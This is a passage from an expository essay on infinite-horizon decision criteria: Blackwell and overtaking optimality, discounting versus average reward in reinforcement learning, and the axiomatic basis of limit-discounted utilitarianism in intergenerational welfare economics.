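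The weaker standard also accepts some poor policies. In one example from the literature, an agent can either receive 0 forever or repeatedly receive 1 and lose it a day later. The second policy's stream (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) has a running total of 1 at odd dates and 0 at even ones, so it does not stay strictly ahead of the zero stream at all long horizons. Receiving 0 forever is therefore sporadically overtaking optimal, even though the alternating policy has a higher discounted value for every δ and a bias that is higher by ½.

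Overtaking is more useful when an agent can switch between plans at little cost. Schochetman and Smith (2004), in *Optimality Criteria for Deterministic Discrete Time Infinite Horizon Optimization*, study problems without randomness, in which costs and options may change over time. They call a plan *efficient* if it reaches each state along its path at the lowest possible cost, and show that such plans exist under mild conditions. If discounted costs per period shrink to zero, although their total is infinite, and the agent can join any other feasible path within a bounded time, then every efficient plan is overtaking optimal. Roughly, this is because an agent on a worse path can switch to a better one, and the cost of switching shrinks toward zero over time. In the example with collecting and waiting, the agent can never switch paths, because the first choice permanently determines whether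 the 2s arrive on odd or even days.

### Infinitely many states

The existence proof relies on a last crossing, which may not exist when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, at the start, between two infinite sequences of states. One yields the factorial-block stream and the other yields a constant 0.9. As δ tends to 1, the discounted average of the factorial-block stream keeps moving between about ¾ and 1, so the better choice changes infinitely often and neither choice is 1-optimal or Blackwell optimal.

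If the constant corridor yields 0.7 instead, the factorial-block corridor is better for every δ close enough to 1, so it is Blackwell optimal. Average overtaking does not rank the two, because the factorial-block corridor stays behind long enough after each long block of 0s to make its average lead negative, and the following 1s then make it positive again. Its average reward also repeatedly falls to about ½, so a cautious agent who judges policies by the lower limit of that average would choose the constant 0.7.

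Flynn's *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming* (1976) showed that in problems with a countably infinite set of states, Blackwell's and Veinott's criteria may no longer be equivalent, and a policy that is optimal under either may fail to maximise the long-run average. It also gave conditions that rule out each failure. The conditions that make the two criteria equivalent are stronger than those that ensure a policy optimal under either also maximises the long-run average.

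Difficulties can arise even when averages converge. According to *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, Lehrer and Sorin constructed a problem with countably infinite states, finitely many actions and no randomness, in which the best discounted value and the best average over n periods converge to different limits. In their problem, no policy is even approximately best for all high discount factors.

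One way to exclude such cases is to require the system to keep returning to some fixed state, which never happens in the corridors. Hordijk's *Regenerative Markov decision models* showed that, under a condition of this kind, policies that are optimal under discounting lead to average-overtaking optimal policies in the limit as δ tends to 1.

### Unknown probabilities

Even with finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist if the agent does not know the transition probabilities. In a *robust* MDP, the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in some set, and judges each policy by the worst case in that set. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) gives a robust MDP with two actions in which the worst-case values cross infinitely often as δ tends to 1.

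In this construction, each action has its own set of possible probabilities with a curved boundary, and the worst case moves along that boundary as δ rises. The two boundaries intersect infinitely often, so the better action keeps changing. This cannot happen with known probabilities, because the values are then ratios of polynomials. Nor can it happen if the sets have flat sides and finitely many corners, because the worst case then settles at one corner.

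This has little practical effect in this type of problem, where the worst case for each action in each state is chosen separately. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, when discounted values are multiplied by 1 − δ to make them averages, some stationary policy always comes within any given margin of the best for all high enough δ. Such a policy also has the best worst-case long-run average. But multiplying by 1 − δ makes any finite difference in value vanish as δ approaches 1, so the result loses much of the ability to distinguish between policies that Blackwell's criteria had added to the long-run average. Grand-Clément and colleagues also show that an exactly Blackwell-optimal policy exists for nearly all the uncertainty sets used in practice.

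The results are worse when a single unknown affects several actions. In a game called the Big Match, an unknown number p between 0 and 1 determines the rewards of two actions. Stopping ends the game and gives a reward of 1 forever with probability 1 − p, or 0 forever with probability p. Continuing gives an average reward of p and lets the agent choose again.

For a given discount factor δ, one optimal policy is to stop with probability 1 − δ in each period. An agent who follows this policy will eventually stop, and will then receive 0 forever if p is 1. The policy's worst-case long-run average is therefore 0, however close δ is to 1. Tossing a coin in the first period to decide whether to stop or continue forever guarantees an average of ½, because stopping yields 1 − p and continuing yields p. This policy is not stationary, since it treats the first period differently from the rest, and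 no stationary policy guarantees more than 0.

In another of their examples, no policy has the best worst-case average. The agent can guarantee at least 1 − ε by using a certain action with a small probability ε in each period, so the guarantee can be arbitrarily close to 1. It cannot reach 1, because using the action with any positive probability leaves some chance of ending up with nothing, and never using it reduces the guarantee to 0. As with Gale's cake, each policy is worse than some other, and the policies whose guarantees approach 1 converge to one of the worst policies.

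## Discounting and average reward in reinforcement learning

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can prepare for the worst case or learn from experience which actions lead to high rewards. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by acting, observing the rewards and states that follow, and updating its estimates. Most learning algorithms discount future rewards, even in problems where the timing of rewards does not matter.

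### Why learning algorithms discount

A common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. When the agent receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The target depends on another estimate, which may also be wrong, but discounting limits the damage. If every estimate is off by at most D, the expected targets are off by at most δD. Replacing all the estimates with their expected targets therefore cuts the largest error by at least a factor of δ, which makes the update a *contraction*. At δ = 0.99, 459 rounds reduce the error to 1 per cent of its original size. At δ = 1 there is no such guarantee.

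Discounting also keeps the estimates finite in tasks that never end, and it makes samples less noisy. If rewards vary independently with variance 1, the variance of their undiscounted sum grows without limit, but discounting holds it to 1/(1 − δ²), which is about 5 at δ = 0.9 and 50 at δ = 0.99.

These advantages weaken as δ approaches 1. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) cites bounds on the work required. The bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − δ) when the probabilities are known, and to 1/(1 − δ)³ for some methods that have to learn them. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first bound by about 10 and the second by about 1,000.

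### When the discount factor belongs to the problem

Grand-Clément and colleagues contrast finance, where discounting can be part of the model, with game-playing, where the discount factor is used to help the algorithm and may have no natural meaning. A constant risk that the process will end also makes discounting part of the model, as in the survival argument.

Discounting is sometimes used because it favours early rewards. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train language models to reach correct answers with less text. Among equally accurate policies, discounting favours the one that uses the least text, but if δ is too far below 1, it can also favour a shorter policy that is less accurate. If one policy is right 90 per cent of the time after 1,000 steps and another is right 80 per cent of the time after 500, discounting favours the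 less accurate one for any δ below about 0.9998.

Changing the discount factor δ often changes which policy is best, which should not happen if discounting is only a device. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), which calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack", gives an example in which an agent can reach a goal in five steps costing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or stay where it is at a cost of 1 per step forever. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and staying costs infinitely much. At δ = 0.9, reaching the goal costs about 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the agent stays. It prefers the goal only when δ is above about 0.916.

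*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent picks the wrong one of two loops if its discount factor δ is below 3^(−1/5), or about 0.80. The same threshold arises if one loop pays 5 every five steps and the other pays 20 every ten. The second loop earns twice as much per step, but an agent with δ below the threshold takes the first because it pays sooner.

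### Learning the average reward

Anton Schwartz's R-learning (1993) removes the discount factor. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, credit him with the first reinforcement-learning algorithm for maximising average reward, and note that Sridhar Mahadevan reviewed its variants in 1996. The update is

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + α[r − g + max R(s′, b) − R(s, a)],

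where g is the current estimate of the gain, the long-run average reward. Because the algorithm subtracts g at every step, the estimates need not grow without limit. R(s, a) estimates how much more the agent will collect in total than the average rate would give it, if it starts with action a in state s. This is the bias from the previous section, apart from a constant.

In the machine example from that section, the gain was 8, and the bias was 4 when the machine was working and −16 when it was broken. A working machine earns 10, which is 2 above the average, and its expected bias the next day is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2. These add up to 4, the bias of a working machine, so the expected update is zero when the values are correct.

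The agent also has to learn g. Whenever it takes the action it currently thinks best, it moves g a little towards

r + max R(s′, b) − max R(s, b).

With the correct biases, this quantity is 10 if a working machine keeps working, and 10 − 16 − 4 = −10 if it breaks down. Its average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, the correct long-run average. The agent can estimate this average from single days because the change in bias accounts for each day's effect on later days.

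Without discounting, the update is no longer a contraction. Adding 100 to both biases leaves every equation true, so the equations determine only the difference between the biases. The average reward can also jump when a policy changes slightly. Suppose an agent receives 1 a day until it leaves a certain state, and 0 a day afterwards. If it never leaves, its average reward is 1. If it leaves with a probability of one in 10,000 each day, its average reward is 0, although its discounted value at δ = 0.99 falls by only about 1 per cent.

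To avoid these difficulties, many average-reward algorithms assume that the agent can always get from one part of the environment to another, or that every policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that the second assumption can be very hard to check, even when every transition probability is known.

### Why the discount factor can drop out

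Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is a problem in principle, not just an inconvenience, in *continuing* tasks, which have no natural end. A policy is normally called discounted-optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can set its action separately in each state. In large problems, the agent must instead compute its actions from a limited number of parameters, which is called *function approximation*. It may then have no available policy that is best from every state.

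Suppose the agent has to take the same action in states X and Y. Action A pays 1 in X and nothing in Y, while action B does the reverse. Whatever the agent does, the next state is X with probability 0.6. At δ = 0.5, the discounted values are:

| | Starting in X | Starting in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Neither policy is better from both states. To choose between them, the agent has to decide how much weight each starting state should get.

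An obvious choice is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. Let d(s) be the long-run fraction of time that a policy spends in state s, r(s) its expected reward there and v(s) its discounted value. Then

v(s) = r(s) + δ × (expected v of the next state).

Now average both sides over the states, using the weights d(s). The average of r(s) is the gain g. If the agent starts in a state drawn at random with these weights, its next state has the same probabilities, so the average of v is the same one step later. Writing V for that average,

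V = g + δV, and therefore V = g/(1 − δ).

In the example, always choosing A has an average value of 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is its gain of 0.6 divided by 0.5. Always choosing B has an average value of 0.8. Any other discount factor would also multiply both gains by the same number, so the ranking would not change. An agent that maximises this average therefore maximises average reward.

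The result applies to stationary policies whose state-visit frequencies converge to the same values from any starting state. It also holds for other discount weights, provided they have a finite sum and do not depend on the state. It does not cover the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + d), whose sum is infinite.

It also relies on giving each policy its own weights. In the choice between collecting and waiting, the agent never returns to its starting state, so that state gets no weight. Both policies then have the same average value, whatever the reward for waiting in the first period. The discount factor drops out only because the weights exclude everything that happens before the agent settles into its long-run behavior.

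Discounted problems can still be well defined. A policy that is best from every state exists whenever the agent can choose its action separately in each one. If it can't, the objective can weight the states by fixed starting probabilities, as Grand-Clément and colleagues do in defining the discounted return. In the example, an agent that starts in Y with δ = 0.5 should choose B. Naik and colleagues consider this objective and reject it because it overweights the beginning of the agent's life. That may be a good reason to prefer average reward, but the claim in their title holds only for the usual state-by-state definition.

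Despite the result, the discount factor can still change what an agent does under Q-learning, which picks the action that looks best in the current state and does not maximise the weighted average. When Naik and colleagues offer an agent a reward of 1 immediately or 2 after five steps, it takes the 1 if δ is low and the 2 if δ is high.

### The Blackwell discount factor

Raising δ until the optimal policy stops changing seems a natural solution. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the lowest threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal, and prove that it exists in every finite MDP. Given this threshold, an ordinary discounting algorithm could find a Blackwell-optimal policy.

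This threshold can be higher than the point from which a given Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between three actions with discounted values of

1, 6δ − 8δ² and (8/3)δ − (16/9)δ².

The first action is optimal for every δ from ½ upwards and is the only Blackwell-optimal action. But at δ = ¾ the third action also has a value of 1, so an algorithm that uses this discount factor might return the third action. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore ¾.

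In the choice between collecting and waiting, the threshold is the crossing point 2/c − 1, or about 0.905 for c = 1.05. This threshold approaches 1 as c falls towards 1, so any bound that covers every problem must depend on how finely the rewards can differ.

Grand-Clément and Petrik assume that every reward and probability is a whole number divided by m. If there are S states and no reward has a numerator larger than R, the Blackwell discount factor is below

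1 − 1/(2N^(N/2+2) × (L + 1)^N),

where N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S × R × m^(2S) × 4^S. To prove this, they show that the discount factors at which two policies have equal value are roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The number 1 is also a root of that polynomial, and two different roots can't be arbitrarily close together.

The bound is extremely conservative. With c = 1.05, the choice between collecting and waiting has S = 3, m = 20 and R = 40, which gives a bound of about 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁶⁴, while the true threshold is 0.905. Methods whose work grows with 1/(1 − δ) would be useless with δ so close to 1. Linear programming can still solve the problem in polynomial time, because its running time depends on the number of digits in δ. The bound therefore reduces average-reward problems to discounted ones without assumptions about how the states connect. Gaubert and colleagues note that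 researchers had already found such a reduction in 2009 for a class of two-player games that includes MDPs as the one-player case.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve the bound greatly by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because a policy is optimal if no change in a single state improves it. They show that at the threshold (1 − δ)/δ is at least

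1/(4W × M^(S−1) × C),

where W is the largest reward in absolute value, once all rewards are whole numbers, and M is the common denominator of the transition probabilities. C is the number of ways of choosing half of S + 1 objects, rounding the half down. Multiplying the rewards in the example by 20 gives W = 40, M = 1 and C = 6, so the threshold is at most 960/961, or about 0.999.

Some problems need a discount factor δ extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a case in which an agent can either do nothing or repeatedly accept a loss for a small chance of a permanent reward. Suppose each attempt brings a loss of 1 and has to pass nine stages in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. Passing all nine brings a reward of 1 per period forever. An attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻⁹, so it is worth making only if δ is above about 1 − 10⁻⁹. An agent would need about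 a billion attempts on average to discover the reward, so a learning algorithm can't be expected to find this threshold by trial and error.

Naik and colleagues had already objected that the critical discount factor depends on an environment the agent does not know, and that learning becomes unstable as δ approaches 1. The bounds partly answer the first objection, because they can be calculated from just the number of states and limits on the rewards and probabilities. But they often give a δ at which learning would be impractical, which makes the second objection more serious.

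Maximising average reward alone can be easier than achieving Blackwell optimality, because δ may not have to be as close to 1. Gaubert and colleagues report that, in problems without chance, a 1996 result by Uri Zwick and Michael Paterson implies that 1/(1 − δ) never has to exceed 8WS³ to maximise average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues construct problems without chance in which 1/(1 − δ) has to grow faster than any power of the number of states to achieve Blackwell optimality.

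*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) uses Blackwell thresholds to study policy iteration, which repeatedly replaces actions with better ones. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends Blackwell optimality to agents that care about risk as well as expected reward. It also notes that a survey of open problems listed a better understanding of Blackwell optimality among the field's pressing questions.

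### Weights that change with date or state

A discount factor can also change over time. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives each date its own weight and requires only that the weights never increase and have a finite sum. At any date k, the agent takes the weighted average of all rewards from k onwards. Because a reward's weight depends on its date rather than on how far away it is, the relative weight of two dates never changes, and the agent stays time consistent.

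With a constant discount factor δ of 0.95, half the remaining weight always falls within the next 14 steps. If date k instead has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the total weight from k onwards is 1/k, so half of it falls within the next k steps. The agent therefore looks about 10 steps ahead at date 10 and about 1,000 steps ahead at date 1,000. Nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, but the agent's choices depend on which step is counted as date 1.

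Hutter compares the average reward since the first date with the discounted value of future rewards as the agent ages. If both converge, they converge to the same limit, for any bounded rewards and even if the environment is not an MDP. In Frobenius's theorem, by contrast, the starting date stays fixed and the discount factor approaches 1.

But one limit can exist without the other. For the alternating stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), the average reward tends to ½, but with δ = 0.99, discounted value, expressed as an average, keeps switching between about 0.5025 and 0.4975. The average also tends to ½ for a stream of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. There, an agent with a constant δ eventually gives little weight to rewards beyond the current block, so its discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent's horizon grows faster than the blocks,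 and discounted value tends to ½ as well.

Hutter proved that, in general, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, a limit for the average guarantees one for discounted value. If the horizon grows at most that fast, a limit for discounted value guarantees one for the average. The theorem is about a single stream of rewards and does not imply that agents maximising the two measures will choose the same actions.

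The discount factor can also depend on the state. Suppose a safe routine pays 1 per step with a 0.1 per cent risk of ending the process each time, and a dangerous one pays 2 with a 1 per cent risk. If the first reward is certain, the expected totals are 1/0.001 = 1,000 and 2/0.01 = 200, so the safe routine is better. Any constant discount factor would favour the dangerous one, as would the average reward per step while the process lasts. The discount factor affects the ranking here because it differs between states, whereas the derivation of g/(1 − δ) assumed it was the same in every state.

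In 2019 Silviu Pitis derived state-dependent discounting from axioms about rational preferences, much as Koopmans had derived a constant discount factor. Pitis's factor can depend on both the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 for some state-action pairs as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

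## Limit-discounted utilitarianism and its predecessors

Koopmans derived discounting from axioms about time. Jonsson and Voorneveld wanted a criterion that keeps the convenience of discounting but still treats generations equally. Their criterion, limit-discounted utilitarianism (LDU), ranks stream u at least as high as v if the lower limit of

(u₁ − v₁) + δ(u₂ − v₂) + δ²(u₃ − v₃) + ...

is at least zero as δ tends to 1. If this sum settles down to a limit, the limit is the Abel sum of the differences, and its sign decides the ranking. If the sum keeps fluctuating, u ranks at least as high as v only if the sum eventually stays above −ε for every positive ε.

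LDU discounts the differences between streams because the discounted sum of a single stream may have no finite limit as δ approaches 1. The discounted sums of (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) both grow without bound, but the difference between them is 1/(1 − δ), which is always positive. Taking the limit makes LDU treat different times equally. Swapping the first two entries of (3, 0, 0, ...) lowers the discounted sum by 0.03 at δ = 0.99 and by 0.003 at δ = 0.999, and this reduction goes to 0 as δ approaches 1.

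### The price of a delay

The main axiom behind LDU is the *Compensation Principle*. If a stream u has a long-run average, u is exactly as good as the stream formed by postponing u one period and putting that average in the first period. For the alternating stream a, this makes (½, a) exactly as good as a. By Strong Pareto, (½, a) is better than (0, a), so by transitivity a is also better than (0, a).

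Jonsson and Voorneveld use stationarity to argue for the average. Take the stream u = (3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, ...), whose average is 1, and suppose that some amount c makes up for a delay of one period. By stationarity, the same amount makes up for a second period and a third, so (c, c, c, u) is as good as u. The two streams differ only in their first three entries, which add up to 3c in (c, c, c, u) and 3 in u. Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and additivity then require c to be 1.

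The same argument works for every stream that eventually repeats. To extend it to other streams, Jonsson and Voorneveld add a weaker version of Brock's axiom about long horizons. It requires u to be at least as good as v if, for every n from some point on, u cut off after date n is better than v cut off after date n. The average is then the only possible compensation for any stream whose average over every sufficiently long stretch is close to its long-run average, wherever the stretch begins.

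This argument proves only that no other compensation could be right. Overtaking satisfies every condition the argument uses, yet under overtaking no compensation c makes a and (c, a) equally good. The Compensation Principle adds the assumption that some compensation exactly offsets a delay, which someone who thinks the two streams are hard to compare need not accept.

The principle also applies to streams that the argument does not cover, such as a 0 followed by a 1, then two 0s and two 1s, then three 0s and three 1s, and so on. This stream's long-run average is ½, but it contains runs of 0s of every length. Under the principle, the loss from a delay is still ½.

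A planner who accepts the principle has a kind of time preference, although not impatience in Koopmans's sense. She is indifferent to swapping any two generations but regards an uncompensated delay of the whole stream as a loss. Asheim and colleagues' objection that a preference for a over (0, a) depends on the order of the dates still applies.

The break-even value of c is still ½ if the planner counts in half-years and each year's utility is split equally between its two halves. After the first half-year, the lead of a over (c, a) cycles through 1 − c, ½ − c, −c and ½ − c, so its average is still ½ − c. Counting in two-year periods from the start, however, changes the break-even value to zero.

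### Turning a comparison into a delay

Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that any criterion satisfying strong Pareto, additivity and the Compensation Principle agrees with LDU on every pair of bounded streams whose differences either eventually repeat or have a finite sum.

The proof depends on a simple identity. Let s be the stream of running totals of the differences between u and v. Each difference is the change in the running total from one date to the next, so

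u − v = s − (0, s).

By additivity, u is at least as good as v exactly when s is at least as good as s postponed without compensation. The identity therefore reduces any comparison of two streams to a comparison of one stream with its postponement, which we can make using the Compensation Principle.

Suppose one plan gives 3 to the first generation in every three, u = (3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, ...), and the other gives everyone 1. The differences are 2, −1, −1, repeated forever, so their running sums are s = (2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, ...), whose average is 1.

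1. By the Compensation Principle, s is as good as (1, s).
2. By Strong Pareto, (1, s) is better than (0, s), so s is better than (0, s).
3. By additivity, u is better than the constant stream.

If the 3 arrives at the end of each cycle instead, s becomes (−1, −2, 0, ...), with an average of −1, and the constant stream is better. If it arrives in the middle, s is (−1, 1, 0, ...), with an average of zero, and the two streams are equally good. The average of s is the Cesàro sum of the differences. By Frobenius's theorem, this equals their Abel sum, so LDU gives the same ranking.

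When one stream has a higher long-run average, the running totals grow without limit, so s is not a bounded stream and the proof has to lower the better stream first. For example, (0, 3, 0, 3, ...) averages 1½ and (1, 1, 1, ...) averages 1. Subtracting 1 from the first stream at every even date from date 4 gives (0, 3, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...), whose cumulative lead over the constant stream is −1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... This lead averages ½, so the lowered stream is better than the constant one, and by Strong Pareto the original is better still.

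LDU and Veinott's average-overtaking criterion both satisfy the theorem's three axioms, but they disagree about some pairs involving the factorial-block stream, whose running totals have no average. The theorem therefore does not single out LDU on all bounded streams.

### Comparison with rival criteria

Jonsson and Voorneveld compare LDU with three criteria from welfare economics. Besides the conditions already described, they use *Total Utility*, which requires that if the differences between two streams have a finite sum, the sign of that sum decides the ranking.

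| Condition | LDU | Basu–Mitra | Overtaking | Catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Finite anonymity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stationarity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Additivity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Agreement with long horizons | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Total Utility | yes | no | no | yes |
| Compensation Principle | yes | no | no | no |

Overtaking violates Total Utility because it prefers (½, ¼, ⅛, ...) to its postponement. The Basu–Mitra criterion does not rank this pair, while LDU, like catching up, treats the streams as equal.

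LDU makes every ranking that the Basu–Mitra criterion makes, including the strict ones. It also ranks u at least as high as v whenever overtaking or catching up does, but it sometimes replaces a strict preference with a tie. For example, suppose a stream has a 1 at dates 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a 0 everywhere else. Its running total exceeds that of the same stream postponed by one period by 1 at those dates and equals it at all others, so catching up prefers the original. LDU ranks the two equally because the stream's long-run average is zero.

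Because of this tie, a bonus of a millionth of a unit to the first generation is enough under LDU to justify postponing infinitely many units of welfare, which not everyone will like. The catching-up criterion does not rank the two streams when the bonus is between 0 and 1. LDU's answer makes sense if what matters is how often the original stream is ahead, since it is ahead on only 19 of the first million dates.

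LDU also ranks pairs that all three rivals leave unranked. One pair is the alternating stream and (c, a), with c strictly between 0 and 1, where the ranking depends on whether c is above or below ½. Another is the constant stream and the three-year cycle with a 3 in its middle year. The cycle's lead over the constant stream keeps changing sign, so neither overtaking nor catching up ranks the pair, while LDU ranks the two streams as equal.

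Jonsson and Voorneveld define LDU only for bounded streams, but its formula can also compare some unbounded ones. It ranks the second of the two zigzagging streams higher, because that stream has the larger discounted sum at every δ above about 0.618 and the difference grows without limit as δ tends to 1. LDU is not complete even on bounded streams, since it does not rank the factorial-block stream against its postponement when the compensation is between ¾ and 1.

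### Blackwell's formula

*An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* writes Blackwell's 1-optimality as a relation between streams. Stream u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of

δ(u₁ − v₁) + δ²(u₂ − v₂) + δ³(u₃ − v₃) + ...

is at least zero as δ tends to 1. This is LDU's sum multiplied by δ. For δ between ½ and 1, multiplying by δ never changes the sign of the sum and at most halves its size. So if one sum eventually stays above −ε for every positive ε, the other does too. The two formulas rank every pair of bounded streams in the same way.

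Blackwell used the formula to compare policies in problems with finitely many states and actions. Even with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 1, a policy that depends on the date can produce any stream of zeros and ones. Blackwell's 1962 criterion therefore already implied that the alternating stream is better than its postponement (0, a). It also implied that, in a problem that also offers a reward of ½, a compensation of ½ makes up for the delay.

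Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Blackwell Optimality*, stated the same relation and credited it to the literature on 1-optimality. Jonsson and Voorneveld acknowledge earlier work more generally, saying in a footnote that researchers in stochastic games (Markov decision problems with several players) and dynamic optimisation have extensively used discount factors tending to 1. They cite Lippman's 1969 letter on Blackwell's and Veinott's criteria, but the paper cites nothing by Blackwell.

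The footnote also cites a predecessor in welfare economics. In 2007 Basu and Mitra defended the relevance of vanishing discount rates as a "robustness check" on their own criterion and credited the idea to the economist Jörgen Weibull. Jonsson and Voorneveld describe LDU as a concrete version of this idea. They trace the inequalities between ordinary and discounted averages to work on stochastic games, and they adapted their proof from one that an anonymous referee suggested.

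Jonsson and Voorneveld call LDU "a new welfare criterion", which is fair if "new" refers to using Blackwell's formula to compare welfare rather than to the formula itself. Blackwell's rewards belonged to a single decision-maker, who could value early rewards more without wronging anyone. When the entries are the welfare of different generations, taking the limit answers Ramsey's objection to discounting, and finite anonymity becomes a moral requirement. Operations researchers also had no reason to compare the formula with the Basu–Mitra criterion or to ask what the formula implied about justice between generations.

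The axioms were new to both fields. According to Jonsson, overtaking was the only one of the best-known criteria for undiscounted decision problems that had been derived from axioms. The Compensation Principle made it possible to derive a formula that had been in use for more than fifty years.

### What a best policy must look like

*An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* also covers decision-makers who accept the basic conditions but not the Compensation Principle. Suppose such a decision-maker's criterion satisfies Strong Pareto, finite anonymity, stationarity, additivity and the weak axiom about long horizons. If it ranks some stationary policy at least as high as every other stationary policy, then that policy is average-overtaking optimal among stationary policies. Since Lippman's equivalence holds in finite problems, the policy is also 1-optimal among stationary policies.

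The choice between collecting, which gives u = (2, 0, 2, 0, ...), and waiting, which gives (c, u), shows why. Suppose c is 0.8 and the decision-maker considers waiting best, so that (0.8, u) is at least as good as u. By stationarity, (0.8, 0.8, u) is at least as good as (0.8, u), and therefore at least as good as u. But (0.8, 0.8, u) and u differ only in their first two entries, which add up to 1.6 and 2 respectively, so the remaining conditions rank u higher. This contradicts the supposition, so her criterion must either recommend collecting or, like overtaking, have no best option.

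The general proof uses the identity u − v = s − (0, s) again. If two stationary policies have the same gain, the running totals s of their differences are the sum of a repeating pattern and a part that converges, so their average is nearly the same over every long stretch. By the argument about delay, s can be at least as good as (0, s) only if this average is at least zero, which is exactly what average overtaking requires. If the gains differ, every criterion that satisfies the five axioms ranks the policy with the higher gain first.

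The theorem does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Jonsson offers two ways to guarantee one. The first is to require that the criterion rank every pair of streams generated by stationary policies and satisfy a continuity condition. Under this condition, if u is better than v whenever the first entry of u gets a bonus, however small, then u without the bonus must be at least as good as v. He admits that these axioms have a technical purpose and no moral or economic one. The second is to assume the Compensation Principle, which together with Strong Pareto and additivity makes the criterion agree with average overtaking on all of these streams.

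At least four of the five axioms are necessary. A criterion that checks running totals only at even dates violates stationarity but satisfies the other four, and it recommends waiting whenever c is positive. Jonsson gives similar examples for Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and additivity. He could not find one for the axiom about long horizons, so the theorem may hold without it.

The paper changed considerably before publication. The 2017 preprint derived the criterion only from the Compensation Principle, Strong Pareto and additivity, and it treated "Blackwell optimal" and "1-optimal" as synonyms. The two criteria differ when c = 1 in the choice above, where only 1-optimality allows waiting. The Compensation Principle requires a tie in that case, so the preprint's theorem was about 1-optimality, despite the preprint's title. The published paper has a different title and distinguishes the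 two criteria.

Jonsson's revised preprint of December 2020 already contained the three main theorems of the published version. The journal article, which came out online in December 2022, added two appendices. One examines whether each axiom is necessary, and the other covers all policies, with any number of states and with unbounded rewards. Running averages may not converge in this more general setting, so Jonsson uses a stronger Compensation Principle, under which their upper limit, when finite, is always enough to compensate for a delay. He proves that every average-overtaking optimal policy is also optimal under any criterion that satisfies this stronger principle, Strong Pareto and additivity.

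The appendix also shows that the earlier result can fail in problems with infinitely many states. There, a criterion can satisfy the five axioms and still select a policy that is not average-overtaking optimal, as 1-optimality sometimes does. Jonsson could not determine whether the result holds in finite problems when the agent can also choose policies that depend on the date.

### Who was right in 2017

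The commenter who doubted that LDU was an advance had two complaints. The technical one was that discounting creates an effective horizon, beyond which even an enormous permanent loss hardly counts. That is true for any fixed discount factor. In the earlier example, a planner with δ = 0.99 accepted the worst possible lives instead of the best for everyone after generation 1,000, in return for a gain of 0.01 to the first generation. The discounted advantage of that choice is

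0.01 − 2δ¹⁰⁰⁰/(1 − δ).

This is slightly positive at δ = 0.99 but negative at δ = 0.991, and it falls without limit as δ tends to 1, so LDU rejects the choice. LDU rejects it however late the permanent loss begins, because LDU does not fix a discount factor, which would make a sufficiently late loss too small to change the verdict.

In *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, Ben West at first accepted the objection. He replied that escaping a dictatorship of the present means giving up conditions such as stationarity, which might be just as counterintuitive. Jonsson then pointed out that the objection does not apply in the limit, and West corrected his reply. The trade-off does not arise either, since LDU satisfies stationarity. LDU does give up completeness and the strong form of continuity that Koopmans assumed.

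The commenter also complained that people must have thought about this before, which was correct, though the commenter cited nothing to support it. West was impressed that limit-discounted utilitarianism can compare any two streams that stationary policies generate in a finite problem, but this already follows from the division of discounted value into gain and bias.

Veinott's 1966 criterion was one answer to West's question about other methods, and it ranks all of these streams exactly as LDU does. West's enthusiasm is easier to understand given the welfare economics he had surveyed, where the best-known criteria still did not rank the alternating stream against its compensated postponement.

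### Are these the only streams that matter?

West argues that LDU may be all we need, and makes clear that this argument does not come from Jonsson. He reasons that a person can plausibly be in only finitely many states during any interval of time, perhaps because a brain has finitely many neurons. He also wonders whether physics allows only finitely many things to affect us in a finite time. If so, the streams that arise in finite Markov decision problems might be the only ones a decision-maker has to compare.

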